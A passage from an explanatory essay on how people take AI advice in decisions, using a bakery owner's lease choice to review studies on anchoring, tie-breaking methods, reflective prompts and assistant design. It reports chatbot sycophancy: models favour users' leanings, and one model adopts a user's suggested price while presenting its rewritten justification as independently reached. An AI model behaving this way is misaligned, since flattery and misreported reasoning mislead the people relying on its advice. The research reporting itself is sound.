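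The bakery owner can't hide her own question from herself. In *When guessing what another person would say is better than giving your own opinion* (2012), Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel propose taking someone else's perspective as a more practical way to reduce the bias. Much of the gain in the calorie studies also came from combining several advisers whose errors partly cancelled out, which a single chatbot doesn't offer.

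*The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, a master's thesis by Joaquin (2023), tested the order of work with a supposed AI. The 183 participants played venture capitalists who estimated start-ups' chances of success from ratings of their leadership, technology, market and competitors. People often react too little to new information, a tendency called conservatism bias. In this task, the bias led to estimates that were too high for weak companies and too low for strong ones.

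People without advice missed the true probability by an average of 20.7 percentage points. Those who saw the AI's estimate along with the company's ratings missed it by 12.7 points, and those who answered first and then saw the AI's estimate missed it by 18.6. Answering first therefore removed about three-quarters of the benefit of the advice, and the remaining improvement wasn't statistically significant. The two groups that saw the AI's estimate expressed almost the same confidence in the AI, so distrust doesn't explain the difference between them.

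Participants heard that the AI was 80% accurate, but its estimates were always exactly right, so yielding to it could only help. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, yielding could only hurt. Writing an answer first looked harmful in the AI experiment and valuable in Deutsch and Gerard's, as we would expect if it made people keep their answers whether the advice was good or bad.

### Separate answers and a tie-breaker

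Studies in which the advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong give a fairer measure of how much this stubbornness harms decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 10 datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Across the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

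People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and in those cases people mostly kept their own answer. They adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and their own answer was correct.

These figures don't show that recording an answer caused the stubbornness. In six of the datasets, the same people judged each case with and without the AI, sometimes weeks apart. In the other four, Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people switched by comparing groups with and without advice. When everyone in the group without advice agreed with the AI on a case, the researchers counted the acceptance rate as zero, which lowers the average.

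Their proposed alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree, uses a person's first answer without ever asking that person to revise it:

1. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and this breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues calculated how accurate this method would have been by pairing people who had judged the same case unaided. It was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average. Its accuracy was 10.4 points higher than with advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. If those two differences stayed the same, the method would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

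Out of every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong. People who received its advice would have been right in about 7 of the 21 and 10 of the 13. Tie-breakers would have been right in about 15 of the 21 and 6 of the 13. Tie-breakers did worse than a coin toss when the AI was wrong, presumably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. In total, they would have settled about 21 disagreements correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for people with advice. But always accepting the AI's answer would also have settled 21 correctly, so on these averages a second person added little accuracy over the AI alone.

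A simplified version of the model that Berger and colleagues use makes the comparison clearer. As before, let *c* be a person's accuracy and *a* the AI's, and assume that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the person accepts right advice with probability *h* and wrong advice with probability *f*. The accuracy of a person with advice is

$$ca + c(1-a)(1-f) + (1-c)a\,h$$

The first term covers cases where both are right, the second those where the person rightly keeps an answer, and the third those where the person rightly switches. With a tie-breaker who is as accurate as the first person, it becomes

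$$ca + c(1-a)\,c + (1-c)a\,c$$

The tie-breaking method depends on the tie-breaker's accuracy instead of the person's ability to judge the advice. With *c* = 0.70, *a* = 0.85 and the average acceptance rates of 34% and 20%, people with advice would be right 76.6% of the time, the tie-breaking method 84.7% and the AI alone 85%. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95%, the method would reach only 88.9%, because tie-breakers would often overrule the AI when it was right. When people are right 70% of the time, the method beats the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below about 84%.

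The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Nobody acted as a tie-breaker in this analysis, and someone who knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed might judge the case differently. The method works less well when people have little skill to contribute. Berger and colleagues compared it with AI advice with explanations. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all involved the fake hotel reviews, which people could identify only 51% of the time.

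Explanations didn't consistently make people more willing to accept the AI's advice or better at judging it. This is some evidence against the idea that people discount advice because they don't know the reasons for it. However, many of these explanations only highlighted important words, and a chatbot that gives a full argument might have more effect.

Someone without a colleague could ask another AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions switched to a correct AI answer 68% of the time on average. This rose to 82% when two AIs gave the same correct answer and fell to 45% when the AIs disagreed. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, more teams abandoned their own correct answer.

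If the bakery owner and the chatbot disagree, she could give her partner the lease, the sales figures and the news about the baker, and ask for his decision before telling him her answer or the chatbot's. If he says to sign, they sign, even if she still has doubts. She should then ask for his reasons and write them down, because being outvoted doesn't give her a reason of her own to sign.

### When stubbornness costs more than anchoring

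Suppose that recording an answer makes someone less likely to accept any contrary advice, right or wrong, and that the probability of accepting it falls by *d*. The person's accuracy then changes by

$$d\,(c-a)$$

Being less open to advice improves accuracy if the person is more accurate than the AI on the questions at hand, and reduces it if the AI is more accurate. This is true even if they tend to make the same mistakes, but the table's middle columns, which show how often each side is right in a disagreement, assume independent errors. The table also assumes that acceptance of advice drops by 20 percentage points.

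| Person's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Only the AI right, per 100 cases | Only the person right, per 100 cases | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 36 | 6 | −6 points |
| 80% | 80% | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | −1 point |
| 90% | 60% | 6 | 36 | +6 points |

Stubbornness therefore hurts a novice with an excellent AI far more than it hurts an expert with the same AI, and it helps an expert whose AI is poor. Recording an answer first could still help people whose AI is more accurate than they are, but only if it reduced their acceptance of wrong advice much more than their acceptance of right advice. For someone who is right 70% of the time, with an AI that is right 85% of the time, the reduction for wrong advice would have to be at least 2.4 times as large in percentage points. For the novice in the first row, it would have to be six times as large. The trainee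 teachers who answered first became more selective, but in the face-matching experiments, people who answered first were misled more often by the AI's mistakes.

In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people could barely identify fake hotel reviews, but the AI was right 87% of the time, so people could have matched or beaten the tie-breaking method just by accepting more of the AI's advice. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, and they were right 88% of the time while the AI was right 84% of the time. Accepting more advice wouldn't have been enough there, and people would have needed to become much better at telling when the AI was right.

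Novices have the most to gain from a good AI's advice, and some research suggests that they are open to it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites studies in which novices followed even poor advice, while experts discounted advice that was better than their own judgment. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. If that pattern is general, writing down an answer first is riskier for experts unless they are more accurate than the AI, because they may already be too attached to their own views.

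But Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how skilled and unskilled people responded to advice, and in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using AI. People evidently aren't very good at adjusting their openness to advice based on the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. The tie-breaking method added 8 percentage points over giving people advice for the least accurate third of people, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, however, all three groups did slightly worse than with advice.

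The bakery owner can write down an answer without committing to defend it. On a question about standard tax rules, where the chatbot is probably more accurate than she is, she could record her answer and decide, before seeing the chatbot's, to follow it unless she can point to a specific fact it has missed. She would then see from her note what she had misunderstood, without being more likely to act on her own answer.

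## What can the AI itself do to protect the user's judgment?

Writing down her reasoning beforehand leaves the bakery owner to protect her own judgment, but developers could build some of that protection into the assistant. When someone who hasn't decided asks for advice, the assistant could answer at once, ask for their view first, make the case for each option, ask questions without giving an answer, or adjust how much help it gives.

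### An answer or only questions

BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment that compared direct advice with questions. BIT is the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company. It gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States four scenarios, each designed to reveal a well-known bias. Everyone saw one of two versions of each scenario, which differed in a detail that shouldn't have changed the answer:

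- Sunk costs: a club has paid for a hotel room, either £300 in full or a £30 deposit, with no refund. A library then offers a better room for free.
- Outcome bias: a taxi driver takes the route that makes fewer drivers late, arrives either on time or late, and chooses a route for the next trip.
- Anchoring: people say whether more or fewer than 100 (or 50,000) babies are born in the United States each day, then estimate the number.
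- Decoy effect: a reader chooses between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that adds the print edition. Half also see a decoy, the print edition alone at the higher price.

One group had no AI, and another could click to open a chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two groups had to message the AI before they could answer. In one of these groups the AI gave advice, and in the other it was instructed to prompt reflection without giving answers. The table shows how much the irrelevant detail changed people's answers, so lower figures mean less bias.

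| Bias | No AI | AI on click | AI shown | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs (share keeping the hotel) | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias (share choosing the worse route) | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring (median estimate of births) | 24,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
| Decoy effect (share choosing the cheap option) | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

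Showing the advice reduced three of the biases but tripled the decoy effect. All four changes were statistically significant, while none of the changes with the reflective AI were. The advice about the magazine was incoherent. The AI warned people that the expensive subscription was a pricing trick when there was no decoy, but when there was one, it correctly identified the trick and still recommended the expensive subscription.

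A smaller bias doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Among people who had seen the number 100, the AI's advice raised the median estimate of daily births in the United States from about 600 to about 8,800. The true figure is about 9,900. They probably replaced the random number with the AI's, which was nearly right. When BIT took the AI away and gave everyone new scenarios about sunk costs and decoys, the groups did not reliably differ.

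The reflective AI did affect answers to a moral question. People are much more likely to approve of diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five than of pushing someone in front of it to save the five. The gap in approval was about 14 percentage points smaller with the reflective AI, perhaps because its questions led people to compare the two cases. This is an improvement only if the cases are morally alike, which philosophers dispute.

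The median participant needed nearly ten minutes with either kind of compulsory chat, compared with six without AI. Only 70% of people who got advice and 65% of those who got reflective questions finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. The people who finished may have differed from those who dropped out, and BIT warns that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse.

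### Which questions to ask

Specific questions may work better than general prompts to reflect. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort, but people thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

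Users' ratings are therefore a poor guide to which questions work. In *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), the 128 participants felt that an agent designed to broaden their thinking supported reflection better than an ordinary one, but this is weak evidence that they made better decisions.

Assistants also increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested the effect of these questions on 180 people, who each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions before answering. Two of the three answers the assistant gave each participant broke a requirement shown on the participant's screen. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might say that they wanted to install it themselves, and the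 assistant might recommend a lock that they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the answer, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%, and 76% of the sound answers, compared with 61%. Acceptance rose by similar amounts for both, so the questions seem to have made people more accepting without making them better at spotting mistakes.

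People were more likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the assistant had already dealt with those parts, or that the answer looked right because it matched their stated preference.

The questions still clearly helped, because people needed fewer changes to make the answer fit their preferences. If the chatbot had asked the bakery owner about staff, she would have told it the news about her baker, and its advice would probably have been better. But after answering, she might assume that the chatbot had accounted for staffing and not check.

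Zheng and colleagues' assistant asked people what they preferred, not what they thought the right decision was. An assistant that asked for the user's decision would make the user judge first, which has had mixed results, and the AI would also see the user's view before forming its own answer.

### Adjusting the amount of help

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses how to help each person with each question. It can give a recommendation with an explanation, give only an explanation, let the person request help, or give no help. The system learned from the decisions of 142 people which of these options tends to lead to the best result. Its choice depends on how sure the AI is, how much the person seems to know, and how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call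 need for cognition.

Participants chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person, with help from an AI that was right 71% of the time. In the first experiment, with 316 participants, people with a high need for cognition were right 59% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the system tuned for accuracy, so they and the AI did better together than either did alone. In the second experiment, with 964 participants, the tuned system led to more accurate decisions than always giving recommendations, always giving only explanations, or choosing the type of help at random. Harvard's engineering school describes this as evidence that human oversight of AI needs deliberate design.

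*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the system tuned for accuracy tended to withhold help where the AI was wrong and give a recommendation where it was right. An assistant in ordinary use doesn't have the correct answers to check its own against, so it would have to rely on its own estimate of its uncertainty. If it is confident in a wrong answer about the lease because nobody mentioned the baker, it will give the bakery owner that answer when withholding it would help most.

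The simpler ways of holding back also have problems. People with a low need for cognition rarely requested help when it was optional. Giving only an explanation led to more overreliance than the other kinds of help, perhaps because people worked out the AI's recommendation from it. Tuning the system to improve people's own skills worked less well than tuning it for accuracy. It taught better than the accuracy-tuned system only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

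The AI can also rule out some options and leave the person to choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) cites earlier classification tasks in which experts using systems that controlled how much of the decision was left to them did better than experts or software alone. This approach suits a choice among many options better than a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to sign a lease. Experts in *GroundWork* (2026) disagreed about when an AI should enter their analysis, and the paper concludes that this should depend on how far their own reasoning has got.

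### When the AI knows what the user thinks

An assistant that knows the user's view may simply support it, which researchers call sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured this in 30 kinds of decision, such as how much to invest or give to a stranger. The 1,510 participants first said which way they were leaning, and the suggested opening message to the chatbot included that leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning.

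Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024.

Even so, talking to the chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Without it, their final choices were about one standard deviation apart, and with it the gap was about a fifth smaller. Most of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected the gap to widen. When the chatbot had instructions to be more supportive, 77% of the considerations it raised favoured the person's leaning, and the gap was about the same as without the chatbot.

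These results make sycophancy look less harmful than many people feared. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. But the narrower gap doesn't show that people kept their independence, because two people anchored on the same AI's view would also move closer together. No group hid its leaning from the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have led to better decisions.

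Talking to a user can also change what the AI recommends. The model in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tests when researchers asked it directly. When it advised people in conversation, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as human advisers. The paper attributes the lower figure to the model accommodating the user's perspective.

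How much the AI's agreement should reassure someone depends on how often it would have agreed if they were wrong. Let *q* be the probability that it agrees with a correct view and *r* the probability that it agrees with an incorrect one. Its agreement should then multiply the odds that the view is correct by

$$\frac{q}{r}$$

Suppose the bakery owner is 60% sure that refusing is right, and the chatbot agrees. If *q* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.1, she should now be 93% sure. If the chatbot tends to support whatever she says, raising *r* to 0.6, she should be only 69% sure. These values are invented, but *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows how much the ratio of *q* to *r* can vary by subject. In its tests, a model responded to statements on both sides of various topics. On seven topics, most of them matters of taste such as tea or coffee, the model agreed with both sides, 93% of the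 time on average, so its agreement carried no information. On firmly established facts, it agreed with at least 55% of the correct statements and fewer than 6% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of at least nine.

She could run a similar test by opening two new chats and saying in one that she is leaning towards signing and in the other that she is leaning towards refusing. If the chatbot supports her both times, she should ignore its support and look only at the facts it gives.

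### Asking for the case on each side

An assistant could also counter sycophancy by making the case for each option, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggested after the Anthropic trial. Buçinca and colleagues describe a similar proposal, evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against a decision after the person has made a first choice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together when more of the chatbot's considerations went against the user's leaning. Participants also found the chatbot slightly less useful when it was more supportive of their leaning, so developers wouldn't necessarily lose users by including more objections.

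Making a case for each side lengthens the answer and can make a lopsided question look balanced. A list of three reasons to sign and three to refuse doesn't show the bakery owner that losing her only experienced baker matters more than a busy street. The assistant would also need to say how strong each reason is and which facts it depends on.

### When the user pushes back

If a user gets the chatbot's recommendation before revealing her own view, she protects its first answer from sycophancy but not its later ones. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to price a product. They suggested a price either before or after the model had given its own, and collected more than 350,000 recommendations.

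When the suggestion came first, both models gave it less weight the less plausible it was. When it came after the model had recommended a price, a single follow-up message was often enough to make Claude adopt the suggested price and rewrite its justification as if it had worked out that price independently. GPT changed its recommendations more cautiously. After repeated challenges, Claude rejected an absurdly low price of $10, below the $12 production cost, in 87% of the conversations that were still unresolved, but it rejected an equally indefensible $160 in only 19%.

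Larger models may keep their answers more often when challenged, but the problem isn't confined to these two models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study of ten models in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of their answers. It also cites evidence that models' sycophancy changes substantially depending on whether the user phrases a view as a question or an assertion.

An AI can also respond to a challenge by arguing harder for its answer, as Randazzo and colleagues found when they studied consultants who used GPT-4, now a very old model. Cohen and Hage-Youssef cite more recent research in which models analysing investments kept to their first judgment despite evidence against it. So if the bakery owner objects, whether the chatbot gives in or defends its answer more forcefully doesn't show whether she was right. She should change her mind only if it gives her a fact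 or an argument that she can check.

### Private first, then shared

The bakery owner can get a fairly independent second opinion and still have the AI look for mistakes in her record by sharing it in stages:

1. She gives the chatbot the lease, the sales figures and the news about the baker, but not her decision. She asks for the case for each option and a recommendation.
2. She saves the reply and compares it with her record.
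3. She shares the record and asks which of her reasons rest on a mistake, what she has overlooked, and whether the lease meets either of her reversal conditions.
4. If the chatbot then changes its recommendation, she checks what new fact or argument justifies the change. She doesn't count the new recommendation as another independent opinion.

In the first step, she gives the chatbot her facts but not her view. If she withheld both, its advice still wouldn't take the baker into account, so it would be independent but badly informed. Her choice of facts can reveal which way she leans, so she should also include those that favour signing. The doctors' trial suggests that leaving her view out is more reliable than telling a chatbot to ignore it.

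An app could store the user's written reasoning and withhold it from the model until the model had answered. The user would still have to spend a few minutes writing it. A user who has already decided and only wants to find weaknesses in their reasoning can share it from the start, since they aren't asking for an independent opinion.

### When people just want an answer

Many people who ask an AI a question want an answer, not a lesson in decision-making, and there is a good case for giving them the answer. In BIT's experiment, direct advice took no longer than reflective questions and generally did more to reduce bias. The earlier break-even calculation suggests that when the AI is far more accurate than the user on a question, making people answer first may cause more mistakes than it prevents. People can also have good reasons to save their effort for other decisions, and an assistant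 that withholds an answer overrides that choice.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, encourages its models to support people's independent thinking, offer balanced perspectives and avoid sycophancy. It also accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn how to write it.

OpenAI's summary of the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a similar document, includes the principle "Seek the truth together" and compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant. The Model Spec itself allows the model to push back politely when agreeing would go against the user's interests. Users and developers can override most of its guidelines, so someone who wants only an answer can say so. These documents describe intended behaviour, however, and models from both companies were among the 102 that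 favoured the user's leaning.

A chatbot can answer directly and still give the user an assumption to check. It could recommend signing the lease and add that its advice assumes she has an experienced baker for the second shop. She could read that in a few seconds, and it would point her to the fact the chatbot didn't have. Ghosh and colleagues' result gives some reason to think that drawing attention to assumptions helps. However, their participants had to answer questions about the assumptions, and people may skim past a sentence they only have to read.
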